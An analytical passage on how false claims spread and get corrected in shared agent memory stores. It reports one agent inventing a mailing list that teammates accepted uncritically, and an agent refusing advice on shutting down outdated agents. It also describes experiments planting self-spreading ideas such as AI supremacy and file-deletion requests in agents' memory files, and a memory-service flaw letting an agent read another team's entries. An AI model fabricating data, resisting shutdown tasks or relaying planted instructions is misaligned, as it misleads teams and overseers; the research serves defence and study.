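Checking claims before they enter the shared store keeps rejected claims from every later reader, including agents that can't weigh evidence. The check can also examine the whole trace, which may no longer exist when someone retrieves the entry. But the system has to accept or reject each claim before anyone knows what question it will be used to answer or what evidence will arrive later. If the system rejects a true claim for lack of a second source and keeps no record, a second source that arrives later will look like the first.

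A check at retrieval can use all the relevant entries, including those added after a claim was stored, so its result can change as evidence accumulates. However, the false entries remain in the store, so an agent that reads them without the check still gets the false majority. The check also has to run again for every question. CAMA cannot follow a link that was not saved, so even a team that judges evidence at retrieval has to record lineage at admission.

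The two methods could therefore work together, with admission removing clearly unfit claims and retrieval weighing the rest. But there is little evidence yet of how they affect a team over time. Qi and colleagues prepared 35 tasks to test whether false memories would change an agent's later judgements, but had not run them. Lin and colleagues warn that a wrong answer can enter the store as new evidence, but they did not measure what happens after the answer is given.

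### Recognising copies by their mistakes

Dong and colleagues studied this problem long before language-model agents, in websites that copy data from one another without attribution. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, but two others have copied a less accurate list with a few changes. That list and its two copies outvote the correct one for three of the five researchers.

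Their method detects copying from shared mistakes. Two good sources will often agree because both are right, but there are many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources rarely make the same error. Let ε be the probability that a source is wrong about an item, and n the number of possible false values, all equally likely. Two independent sources then give

- the same true value with probability (1 − ε)²
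- the same false value with probability ε²/n

With ε = 0.2 and n = 100, two independent sources share a true value with probability 0.64 and the same false value with probability 0.0004. If one source instead copies 80% of its values from the other, these probabilities are about 0.77 and 0.16. A shared true value therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared false value multiplies them by 400.

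The method uses false values to identify copiers, but it also has to identify copiers to work out which values are false. It therefore starts with a guess and alternates between the two steps until the answers stop changing. It still gives suspected copiers some weight, because they may have checked or added some values themselves. In one example, three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and the three together count as 2.08 votes. In the calculation at the start of this section, 2.08 reports would give a probability of about 0.71, between the 0.43 for copies and the 0.87 for independent reports.

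Dong and colleagues tested ways of allowing for copying on lists of authors from 877 online bookshops and compared the results with the covers of 100 books. A simple vote gave the right authors for 71 books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and weighting shops by their estimated accuracy as well raised it to 87. Weighting by accuracy alone gave 79. In some of their simulations, it did worse than a simple vote, because a source that many others copy agrees with the majority and therefore seems accurate. A memory system that scores agents by how often others agree with them could likewise overrate agents that others copy.

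The bookshop method needs many answers to the same questions from each source, and a shared store may not contain them. Li and colleagues tested this method in the running team, along with the rule of sending all dependent support for review. Reworded copies of false claims still led to false answers in 65% of runs with the bookshop method and 72% with the review rule.

### Separate sources that are wrong together

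Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of copying when the sources are language models, because models make many of the same mistakes without copying each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were logically related. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were statistically independent.

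Kohli summarises the effect with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For the nine models, r was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. At this correlation, adding judges could never raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. According to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority of independent voters who are each better than chance becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. A unanimous answer from nine independent judges as accurate as these models should have been right 99.99% of the time, but the models' unanimous answers were right 91% of the time.

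More capable models are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of 11 that combined such models with smaller open ones was equivalent to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three, because adding less accurate judges can make the result worse even if it increases independence.

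This effective number differs from CAMA's, which counts the origins of the entries at hand but does not measure how often those origins err together. An agent built on the same model as A might separately meet a permission error and wrongly conclude, as A did, that the database is read-only. The store's lineage would not connect the two notes. Errors might be less correlated among agents that run commands than among models judging fixed texts, because the agents receive new evidence from the systems they use, but neither experiment tested this.

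Li and colleagues gave a policy an exact record of copying and found that even perfect knowledge of who copied whom cannot show that an independent claim is true. In the opening example, too, the claim still has a 13% chance of being false after three independent reports, assuming that agents are three times as likely to report it if it is true. If they were just as likely to report it when it is false, the probability that it is true would stay at 0.2 after any number of reports.

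The quality of the evidence can therefore matter more than the number of sources. Suppose someone with the right login tries to change a row. The attempt always fails if the database is read-only, but fails only 1% of the time otherwise, say because of a lost connection. One failure would raise the probability that the database is read-only from 0.2 to 0.96, well above the probability after three independent reports.

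## Ideas carried between agents by memory files

The agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark wrote to a shared store and stopped after six rounds. Many agents keep their own notes instead. A claim then reaches a distant agent only if every agent in between writes it down, reads the note after losing its context, and tells the next agent. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tracked ideas passed on in this way.

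The researchers define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They planted these ideas themselves, had a language model vary the wording, and kept the versions that spread best. The experiments therefore show what memory files can carry, but not how often ordinary mistakes spread this way.

### A coding team and a chain of strangers

In the first setting, six agents work on a software project for 30 turns each. Five of them take programming tasks from a queue, edit shared files, send each other direct messages and keep private notes in a memory file. The sixth has the idea in its instructions and can only send messages. In the fully connected version, it can message all five others. In the "separate" version, it can message only one, which would then have to persuade the other four.

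The researchers tested two fairly harmless ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the dominance of a single country and AI supremacy over humans. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that had started on ordinary programming tasks wrote code for translating whale calls. They also planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no access to email.

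The second setting is a chain of agents that each have their own computer. Two agents meet and can exchange messages for ten turns each, after which the software clears their contexts and leaves only their files. If the second agent has adopted the idea, it starts a new session with an agent it hasn't met. Every agent starts with two editable files. One is an empty memory file, which the agent has to open to read. The other describes the agent's character and goals, and the software inserts it into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. The design follows OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

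The number of carriers could grow with every hop, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings per hop and divided them among the agents that had adopted the idea at the previous hop. The share of these meetings that produced a new carrier estimates p, the probability that a carrier passes the idea on to an agent it meets. An idea tends to spread through a population if each carrier meets more than 1/p others. Each hop starts only from earlier successes, so p can hold steady over ten hops even if few attempts get that far. If p is 0.5 and every carrier meets one other agent, the idea has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving ten hops.

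### What an endorsement in a memory file shows

In the coding team, a language model read each agent's final memory file and scored it from 0 to 3, with only a 3 counting as adoption. An agent that merely repeated someone else's story about whales got a 1. To get a 3, it had to take up the cause itself, for example by planning a conservation project. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried scoring the agents' behaviour and questioning them afterwards, but found these measures noisy.

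An endorsement in a memory file is imperfect evidence that the agent believes the idea. The agents had instructions to record ideas from teammates, and before the last turn they received a message saying that their context was about to disappear and that they should write down what was important to them. Some files could therefore be records of a conversation more than of the agent's convictions. One file, from GPT-5.4, reads like the minutes of a meeting. It lists in shorthand the best argument that only biological beings matter morally, an objection to that argument, and a "suggested" right for machines, all in answer to questions the first agent had asked. An agent playing along with a strange teammate may also write much the same things as one whose goals have changed.

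The score can also miss agents that adopted an idea. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to memory in the AI welfare runs. The researchers attribute this mainly to limited ability, so an empty file doesn't show that an agent rejected the idea.

For ideologies in the chain, the researchers added a better test. After the context was gone and the agent had looked through its files, they asked it questions indirectly related to the ideology, such as how to shut down a fleet of outdated agents. One agent declined to advise on this because it had just read its notes from an earlier session about a promise to value other minds. This still doesn't prove that the agent believed the ideology, but the change in behaviour matters more to a team that relies on its work.

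### Which agents adopted which ideas

In the fully connected team, the harmless ideas spread in most of the models tested. AI supremacy, a harmful idea, spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The researchers had developed the harmful ideas on Gemini after attempts with Haiku failed, so Gemini may have been susceptible partly because they had fitted the wording to it. AI supremacy spread less well than AI welfare even though it was scored by an easier standard. To get a 3 for AI welfare, an agent had to propose specific protections, whereas for AI supremacy a statement that biological thinking is inferior could be enough.

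Models ranked differently in the chain than in the coding team. The researchers also tested four requests for action in the chain, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. They found versions of all four that spread among agents built on Haiku and on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible as Haiku. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers had put the request into its own character file, and it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its character file was empty. A model's general ability was therefore a poor guide to its resistance.

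Agents with no defined character or task adopted ideas most readily. Those with a coding task spread them less because they usually found project files from their previous session, went back to work and forgot to mention the idea, not because the task made them more sceptical. A detailed character didn't in itself protect an agent, and one with the personality of a pirate installed the software and promised to pass on the instructions. Agents became much more suspicious when their instructions described the contact as part of a social network.

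A task would probably have the opposite effect on a mistaken fact, making an agent more likely to pick it up. Agent B looked up the note about the database because it had phone numbers to store, and an agent without a task would not have looked it up.

### The second hop

In the separate version of the coding team, adoption was low because the idea usually failed to get past the agent in the middle. Much of the spread in the fully connected version came from one persistent agent that wrote to everyone, and relatively little from agents that had been persuaded themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, since the researchers had selected these ideas for success in the fully connected team. For the chain, they selected new versions that could survive two hops, and these did much better. The table shows how attempts to pass on the four requested actions turned out:

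| Where the passing agent held the request | Passed on | Passing agent failed to spread it | Receiving agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, in the character file | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, in the character file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The second row covers 88% of the later agents and the third row 12%, which gives an average of about 50% after the first hop. Most of the difference between the two rows comes from agents that never raised the subject. When an agent did raise it, the other agent took up the request about 71% of the time if the request had been in the character file, and about 55% of the time if it had been elsewhere. The software shows an agent its character file in every session, but the agent has to open other files and decide that they matter.

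This probably applies to honest errors as well. If A's guess about the database were in a file that the software loads for every agent, B and C would read it whatever they were working on, whereas in a searchable store they would see it only when they searched for something related.

Ideas also changed as they spread. Three of the ideologies from the coding team survived ten hops in the chain, but the agents' answers to the indirect questions showed little of the original ideology, and less with each hop. Some of the versions selected for the chain kept their content fairly well, while others lost it and continued to spread just as fast. Support for American dominance turned into concern for the Linux system the agents ran on, and a demand for AI rights became a promise to treat the next agent's mind as real. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to agents mixing the idea with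 their default instructions to be helpful, and partly to each agent making the message more acceptable to itself when retelling it. Bartlett's storytellers had similarly turned canoes into boats. Text that agents copied word for word changed less.

So counting the agents that received a message does not show how many hold the original claim. A mistaken fact can change in the same way. "The database is read-only" had become a rule about where to put new customer data by the time B had written its note.

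In runs of 20 hops, all four requests survived, and for two of them, some altered versions spread better than the original in a later test. Several successful versions had picked up the names of agents that had carried them. These names roughly record the request's lineage, but a reader could easily mistake them for independent endorsements. The researchers did not test whether the names caused the improvement. They also deleted the agents' other files between hops, so the requests could pass only through the character file.

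The researchers found much less spread under more natural conditions. When agents could pass ideas on only by posting on a simulated social network, no idea that relied on persuasion alone reached a second new agent. The researchers also searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found some 2,000, by about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts at this kind of spread. Seven accounts that posted in step with one another wrote most of the messages in the most prominent campaign, though the number of posts had made it look as if the idea was passing from agent to agent. A few other agents joined in but stopped soon after the seven did.

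### Why a warning stops these ideas

One paragraph in an agent's instructions prevented almost all of this. It described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply when asked to do something and pass it on. The researchers then searched for versions of the four requests that could overcome the warning in agents built on Haiku. After 15 rounds and more than 150 versions, none had got beyond the first hop. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to clean up its own file. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites these experiments as evidence that the risk is currently easy to mitigate.

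That conclusion is reasonable for ideas of this kind because agents can recognize them by their clear request to be passed on. A version without that request soon died out, and the warning told agents to look for such requests. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have needed no warning because it already treated self-replicating instructions as harmful.

An honest error like A's note contains no request to copy it. B reads the note because it seems to answer a question, and repeats it because it explains a decision. An agent watching for self-spreading ideas would find nothing wrong with the note, so the warning and Sonnet's refusals are unlikely to help much.

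The rates of spread don't apply to honest errors either. The researchers selected ideas for their ability to spread, and no one selects mistaken facts that way. But a mistaken fact about the job arouses less suspicion, and agents have a reason to look for such information. With honest errors too, a note probably has more influence if every session begins with it, and agents probably change a claim when they put it in their own words.

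### A mailing list that never existed

The AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, provides a documented case of honest error. Its agents have their own computers, a group chat and goals that take weeks, and they write and organise their own memories. In 2025, four of them were trying to gather 100 people in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

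All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though human visitors repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. By then the false memory had spread to the whole team, since agents that had no part in inventing the list were planning their work around it. The empty file may have made the memory more convincing, because an empty file with the right name looks more like lost data than like a list nobody ever made.

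The failed searches should have made the agents doubt the list even without the visitors. Suppose they were 90% sure that it existed, and that a day's search would find a real list half the time. The odds after four days without success would be

9 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.56

or a probability of about 36%.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* notes that the organisers had not caught o3 expressing an intention to lie, despite its many convenient falsehoods. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes a habit that would explain the list. When o3 could not find real data, it made up plausible placeholders and later forgot that they were not real. In people, such forgetting would be a failure of source monitoring.

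Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement and says it wasted more than eight hours. The other agents may also have assumed that o3 knew about its own contacts, which would be informational influence. AI Digest reports that they tended to accept o3's claims without question and write them into their memories, so the list may have spread that way. But AI Digest was describing o3's made-up claims in general, and the group chat and the empty file could also have carried the idea of the list from one day to the next.

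A milder case involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often clicked in the wrong place and blamed the software. It recorded these supposed faults in its memory, which led it to expect the next misclick to be a fault too. Its complaints also made other agents doubt their own computers.

Tekofsky calls such events existence proofs, because the Village had one copy of each model and no control group. They show that an honest error can mislead a whole team, but not how often this happens. Later models did better, and GPT-5.2 had not invented resources as o3 had. Some information also failed to spread. Gemini emailed a picture for the story to all the other agents, and they ignored it. AI Digest could not say why some information entered the agents' collective memory and some did not, though the mailing list did promise the people to invite that the team most needed.

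## Correcting a false entry after agents have read it

Human visitors repeatedly told the agents in the AI Village that their mailing list had never existed, but the agents kept looking for it. A shared store should be easier to correct, because whoever runs it can change the text that every agent retrieves. But by the time someone notices an error, other agents may have repeated it in their own entries.

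Suppose an administrator with the right login changes a row in the customer database, which refutes A's entry that the database is read-only. The administrator marks the entry as false, but the store also holds three restatements of it. In a note about using a separate file, B cites A's entry as the basis. A program that lists its sources repeats what A and B wrote in a weekly summary. C writes in a note that nobody can update customer addresses, but cites no source. C has also planned a monthly report around B's file of phone numbers.

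The administrator can delete A's entry, replace it with a newer one, or withdraw it together with everything derived from it:

| | Delete | Replace | Withdraw with everything derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's entry | Gone | Marked as outdated | Withdrawn |
| B's note | Unchanged | Unchanged | Withdrawn |
| Weekly summary | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rebuilt without the claim |
| C's note, which names no source | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
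| B's file and C's plan | Unchanged | Unchanged | Flagged at most, if the agents recorded what they relied on |

### Deleting the original

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information survives when someone deletes only its source. The study was about privacy, but a false claim can survive in the same way as a secret. In the main test, an agent's memory stores a message containing a secret code, and the test software copies the stored messages into a summary. The researchers then delete only the message and ask the agent for the code. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the code in about two-thirds of cases, while an otherwise identical agent that had never received it never did. The true rate may be higher, because the scoring program could reject a correct answer in the wrong format.

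In another test, the memory held only the code's three parts, in separate records, and the rule for joining them. Models from three families still reconstructed the code in 62 to 99% of cases. Similarly, B's note doesn't contain the sentence "The database is read-only", but anyone who reads the note can infer it.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting only the original record left as much of its content in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, or replacing it with a redaction marker each removed the remaining content. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a parent entry by itself does not change the entries derived from it or the records of what agents did.

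Deletion can make the error harder to detect. If A's entry included the error message, deleting the entry removes the evidence that the claim rests on one failed attempt. B's note then refers to a parent entry that no longer exists, so a reader cannot find out how weak its basis was. It would be better to keep A's entry, hide it from ordinary searches and record why it was wrong.

### Replacement in a working service

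Adding a newer entry to record that the database accepts changes gives readers a correct answer, while deletion at best leaves them with no answer. But the store would return the new entry along with three that contradict it. In the Croften benchmark, the consumer often gave only the false answer when a true entry appeared with three or more false ones.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, treat replacement as part of a larger problem and argue that a shared store has to govern four things: who may read an entry (scope), which version is current (time), where an entry came from (provenance) and how it gets from one agent to another (propagation). They tested all four on MemClaw, a memory service that customers already use. They built both MemClaw and the software that tested it, used a single customer account and did not compare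 MemClaw with other systems. They did publish their raw records, and several of their results are unfavorable to MemClaw.

The replacement test used 200 pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different regions for the same computer service. Half of the pairs were submitted one statement after the other, and half with both statements at once. In all 90 pairs where both statements got into the store, MemClaw marked the older entry as outdated and linked the newer one to it within about six seconds. None of the 200 searches that followed returned two current entries for the same fact.

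However, MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 statements as duplicates. It checks for duplicates before storing an entry and for contradictions only afterwards. "The customer database is not read-only" differs from A's entry by one word, so such a duplicate check could reject the correction and keep the error. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first, or relaxing the duplicate check for entries that state their subject and value in a structured form. Some of the rejections occurred because the test statements were too similar to one another, so real corrections may be rejected less often.

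The test also covered only which value was newer, not which was true. If C, still working from its old plan, wrote after the correction that the database is read-only, a rule that always favours the newer entry would restore the error. The contradiction check would miss B's note because it compares entries about the same property of the same thing, and B's note is about where to put phone numbers.

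In the propagation test, one agent wrote 40 facts for its team, and three teammates and two outsiders searched for each. The teammates found the fact in 117 of 120 searches and missed it in three because other entries ranked higher. The outsiders found it in none of their 80 searches. In a separate test of the delay with eight facts, the first search after each write returned the fact, typically in under a second. A correction is therefore available almost immediately, but only to agents that search for it, and B has no reason to look again because it has already made its decision about the phone numbers.

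To test provenance, the test software wrote 50 chains of four entries about invented incidents, such as a rise in failed payments. Each chain went from an observation to a hypothesis, a remedy and a check, and each entry after the first named the one before it. The software traced all 50 chains from the last entry back to the first, with the correct author at every step. In earlier runs, some chains had broken off because the software wrote faster than MemClaw allowed, so the researchers slowed it down.

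This shows that MemClaw preserves links, but not that agents record them, because the test software supplied every link. Correcting A's entry also requires following the links in the opposite direction, from that entry to everything that depends on it. This is harder because an entry can have many descendants, and the search finds only those connected to it by an unbroken chain of links.

### Withdrawing everything that rests on the claim

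Saleh and colleagues withdrew every summary that listed the deleted message as a source and rebuilt it from the remaining messages. After that, the agent no longer revealed the code. This was a best case because their software had recorded every source. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists how reliable such withdrawals are as an open question. Ding and colleagues, who classified 435 works for their survey, call rollback the rarest capability in the memory lifecycle.

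MemTX, a system that Li, Wang and colleagues present in *MemTX* (2026), borrows its method from databases, where a transaction groups changes so that they can take effect together or not at all. An agent that opens a transaction gets a snapshot of the store at that moment. Whatever the agent then writes is a draft that other agents normally cannot read. When the agent asks to commit a draft, MemTX makes four checks:

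1. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9 on a scale that the system's operators set.
2. The period for which the entry is valid must include the present.
3. The entry must survive comparison with others about the same property. If a rival entered the store after the snapshot, MemTX rejects the draft as out of date. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a person.
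4. None of the entries it derives from, however many steps back, may be awaiting withdrawal.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds and outgoing emails, while relevant drafts are pending. Suppose a support agent reads in a faulty record that an order qualifies for a refund. The agent has to commit this claim before it can pay the customer. If the claim later proves false, MemTX withdraws it and follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It withdraws the derived claims, takes the summaries out of use until someone rebuilds them, and marks reversible actions to be undone. If the agent has already paid the refund, MemTX can only record the harm.

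A's guess could have passed all four checks, since A stated it as a fact and nothing in the store contradicted it. But once the administrator had refuted the guess, MemTX would have withdrawn B's note and taken the weekly summary out of use. If B had recorded why it created the separate file, MemTX would also have marked the file for attention. MemTX would not have moved the phone numbers back into the database, because it only records that an action needs undoing.

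The researchers compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 tasks. Sixty contained a trap, such as a false tool result or an update that arrived too late, and 30 were ordinary tasks that a system could fail by blocking too much. A second set of 56 harder tasks combined several problems. These are the shares of tasks completed correctly:

| Model | MemTX, 90 tasks | Best other method | MemTX, harder tasks | Best other method |
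|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

The difference with GPT-5.5 on the first set was not significant. In another 24 tasks involving refunds, MemTX never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while the other methods did in 13 to 50% of cases. Without the step that withdraws descendants, MemTX's success rate on the 90 tasks fell by about 11 percentage points. But the researchers wrote the tasks around the kinds of failure that MemTX addresses and tested it mostly against their own versions of competing systems, so its lead might be smaller elsewhere.

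In the longest chains of derived claims, MemTX sometimes withdrew the false claims without correct ones replacing them. When the researchers ran the harder tasks from a script, without a language model, MemTX failed six. In two of those, it withdrew every false claim, but no correct conclusion replaced them in the available time. In the database example, the administrator would have to add an entry saying that the database accepts changes, or the next agent might repeat A's failed attempt and draw the same conclusion.

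### Links that nobody recorded

An automated check of 5.5 million possible states of MemTX found none in which an active entry relied on a withdrawn one. This result covers only recorded links. In one group of the harder tasks, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed all of these tasks with every model. GPT-5.5 had not declared where the information came from, so MemTX had no link to check. MemTX would miss C's note for the same reason.

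The loss grows with distance from the original. Suppose that agents declare half of what they take from the store, roughly as Claude's agents did in the Croften benchmark. If each entry has one parent and the omissions are independent, a withdrawal reaches a direct restatement with a probability of 0.5, but an entry three steps away with a probability of only

0.5³ ≈ 0.13

Agents could also defeat the check for out-of-date entries by retrying. In some tasks, MemTX correctly rejected an old value because a newer one had arrived since the agent's snapshot. The agent then opened a new transaction, whose snapshot included the newer value. The old value no longer counted as out of date, so MemTX kept whichever value came from the source with more authority. With three of the five models, this defeated the protection in every method. If C tried again to record that the database is read-only, the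 correction would be safe only if the administrator's entry had more authority than C's.

The MemTX paper names provenance that follows the content as the main unsolved problem. A log of retrievals would help, because it records that C read A's entry whether or not C mentions it. The administrator could review everything B and C wrote after reading the entry and send them both the correction. Withdrawing all of those notes automatically would be a mistake, since most would probably have nothing to do with the database.

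Another option is to restore an earlier version of the whole store. *MemTxn* (2026), a separate system despite its name, restores the complete earlier state after a fault. If a team handled the database error this way and returned to the day before A's entry, it would remove C's note even though the note names no parent. It would also remove every true entry written since that day, and the longer the error went unnoticed, the more of these entries would be lost.

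A system that uses links can also withdraw too much, because a claim may have support besides the withdrawn entry. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory that keeps a list of the conversations supporting each claim. When someone deletes a conversation, the system removes it from the list, and removes the claim only if the list is then empty. This protects claims with independent support, but it would also protect a false claim if the list counted an undeclared copy, such as C's note, as independent support.

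None of these methods changes the context of an agent already at work. C can keep using the old claim and write it back to the store until the software clears its context. After that, if nothing in its files or the store repeats the claim, C should be easier to correct than the people who kept a false answer after learning that it was random.

### Limiting who can read an entry

A team can also limit the damage in advance by restricting who reads what. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a store with a private part for each user and a shared part. Every entry m permanently records the agents that contributed to it, A(m), and the resources they used, R(m). When agent a works for user u at time t, it can read

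{ m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

where A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may employ and R(a, t) the set of resources the agent may use. An entry that drew on the customer database is therefore visible only to agents with access to that database. This keeps A's error away from everyone else. It also means that whoever reads the entry could in principle check it at the source, though perhaps with the same limited login as A.

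Such limits reduce the benefit of sharing. In an experiment by Rezazadeh and colleagues, five users asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped, a fully shared memory needed up to 61% fewer calls to the article databases than separate memories did, and answers remained over 90% correct on average. They did not test what happens when a shared entry is wrong. With fewer calls to the databases, agents have fewer chances to notice that an entry differs from its source.

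A limit contains an error only if the software enforces it everywhere, which Margalit and colleagues examined in their remaining test. In each of four six-agent teams, one agent wrote one secret for the team and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Even with a filter for the searcher's team, MemClaw returned the secret in 72 of the 164 searches where it should not have, and failed to return it in four of the 28 where it should have. These figures are hard to reconcile with the propagation test, in which none of 80 searches by outsiders succeeded.

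An agent that knew an entry's ID could also bypass search and fetch the entry directly. In a small follow-up test, an agent with permission to read only its own team's entries fetched another team's entry. The software had checked that both teams belonged to the same customer, but not which team the agent was in. After the researchers reported the flaw, the service's operators fixed it, and all 36 such attempts the next day failed.

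Stricter limits can also keep out agents and people who should have access. *GateMem* (2026) tested this with 91 long simulated histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households, and 2,218 questions about them. In the medical cases with GPT-5.4, adding access rules to an ordinary retrieval system reduced violations of those rules from 25% to 11%, but it also reduced correct answers to legitimate questions from 65% to 37%. In the office cases, violations fell from 30% to 20% without such a drop in correct answers. In one medical example, the system with access rules refused to show a pharmacist a patient's current medication card, which the pharmacist was entitled to see, so the pharmacist could not have noticed a mistake on it.

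The same applies to agents. Suppose that each agent that reads A's entry has a 5% chance of knowing better and correcting it, independently of the others. If only a team of six can read the entry, the chance that at least one of them corrects it is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

If all 24 agents in four such teams can read it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 0.71, but the error can also mislead four times as many agents.

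The agent most likely to know that an entry is false may well be on another team. For example, an agent that manages logins could see that A had lacked permission to change the database. In MemClaw, it would need trust level 2 to read an entry from A's team and level 3 to write one there. At level 2, it could find the mistake but could record the correction only for its own team, where B and C, at level 1, would not see it.

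## Whether a shared entry is memory or testimony

A could have tested its guess about the database before writing it down, and B could have tested it before building on it. Which of them should have checked depends partly on what a shared entry is. People usually act on their own memories without checking them, and we rarely blame them for it, but we expect them to take more care with what others tell them. Developers call these stores memories, but much of what an agent finds in a shared one came from another agent.

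### Otto's notebook with two writers

The best-known example of a memory outside the head comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They also imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street and, in their view, believes the museum is there.

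Suppose Otto's neighbour Ruth wants to help, so she adds the museum's address to his notebook while he is asleep, but she misremembers it as 51st Street. The next day Otto reads her entry without noticing that the handwriting isn't his, and walks to 51st Street. He acts on the same written words as Twin Otto and does the same thing, but the mistake was Ruth's rather than his own.

There is a fairly simple argument that Ruth's entry is part of Otto's memory:

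1. The notebook is always at hand, and Otto finds this entry as easily as any other.
2. He readily consults the notebook when he needs an address, and automatically accepts what he reads.
3. Whatever plays this role in guiding a person's actions is that person's memory.
4. So the entry is part of Otto's memory, and since it is false, he misremembers where the museum is.

The notebook's availability shows little by itself. Michaelian (2012) points out in *Is external memory memory?* that having constant access to someone else's notebook wouldn't make it your memory. Otto relies on his notebook because he wrote the entries himself, so he trusts Ruth's entry for a reason that doesn't apply to it. The fact that the notebook as a whole works as Otto's memory doesn't show that Ruth's entry does.

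Otto also accepts the entry automatically, but only because he takes the handwriting for his own. If he had noticed that it was Ruth's, he might have trusted her anyway or asked her how she knew. Either way, he would have been judging another person. Automatic acceptance isn't typical of human memory either. As Michaelian notes, people often reject what comes to mind after judging its source. He therefore considers a weaker condition, that the person decides whether to accept the information and trusts at least some of it. Otto's notebook meets this condition, but letters from a friend would too.

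The premise about the role is the weakest. Clark and Chalmers claim that information counts as a *belief* because of the role it plays, but people believe many things they don't remember, such as what a passer-by told them a moment ago. Michaelian argues that even Otto's own entries are not memories, because notebooks are designed to keep information unchanged, while human memory selects and reconstructs it. He thinks the notebook could still be part of Otto's mind. If so, Otto could have a false belief about the museum without misremembering anything. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, suspects that the original story is persuasive because it treats Inga's memory as a kind of notebook from the start.

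### Whether Otto must have endorsed the entry

Clark and Chalmers also mention that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, and that it is in the notebook because he did. Twin Otto's wrong address has this history and Ruth's does not, so if memory requires it, the argument above fails.

They were not sure that even belief requires past endorsement. Perhaps, they wrote, people can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever endorsing them. A footnote considers leaving a belief's history out of the account, or keeping it as long as belief depends mainly on present features. They also ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had inserted by tampering with his notebook, and decline to give a categorical answer. Ruth's help is a well-meant version of that case.

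If we drop the condition, Ruth changed Otto's beliefs as soon as she wrote in the notebook, even though he was asleep. That sounds absurd, but someone who rejects the condition could reply that a surgeon might do the same to Inga by altering her brain.

But the condition also seems too strict, because ordinary memory doesn't meet it. According to Michaelian, people store information that seems relevant, including some that they never believed. The participants who recalled a toaster after their partner had named it may not have believed the partner at the time, and we can still say that some of them misremembered the kitchen. A more reasonable condition might be that the information once reached the person through perception or thought. Those participants meet it because they heard the word "toaster" and then stored and recalled it themselves. Ruth's entry fails this condition too, because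 her claim got into the notebook without passing through Otto's mind.

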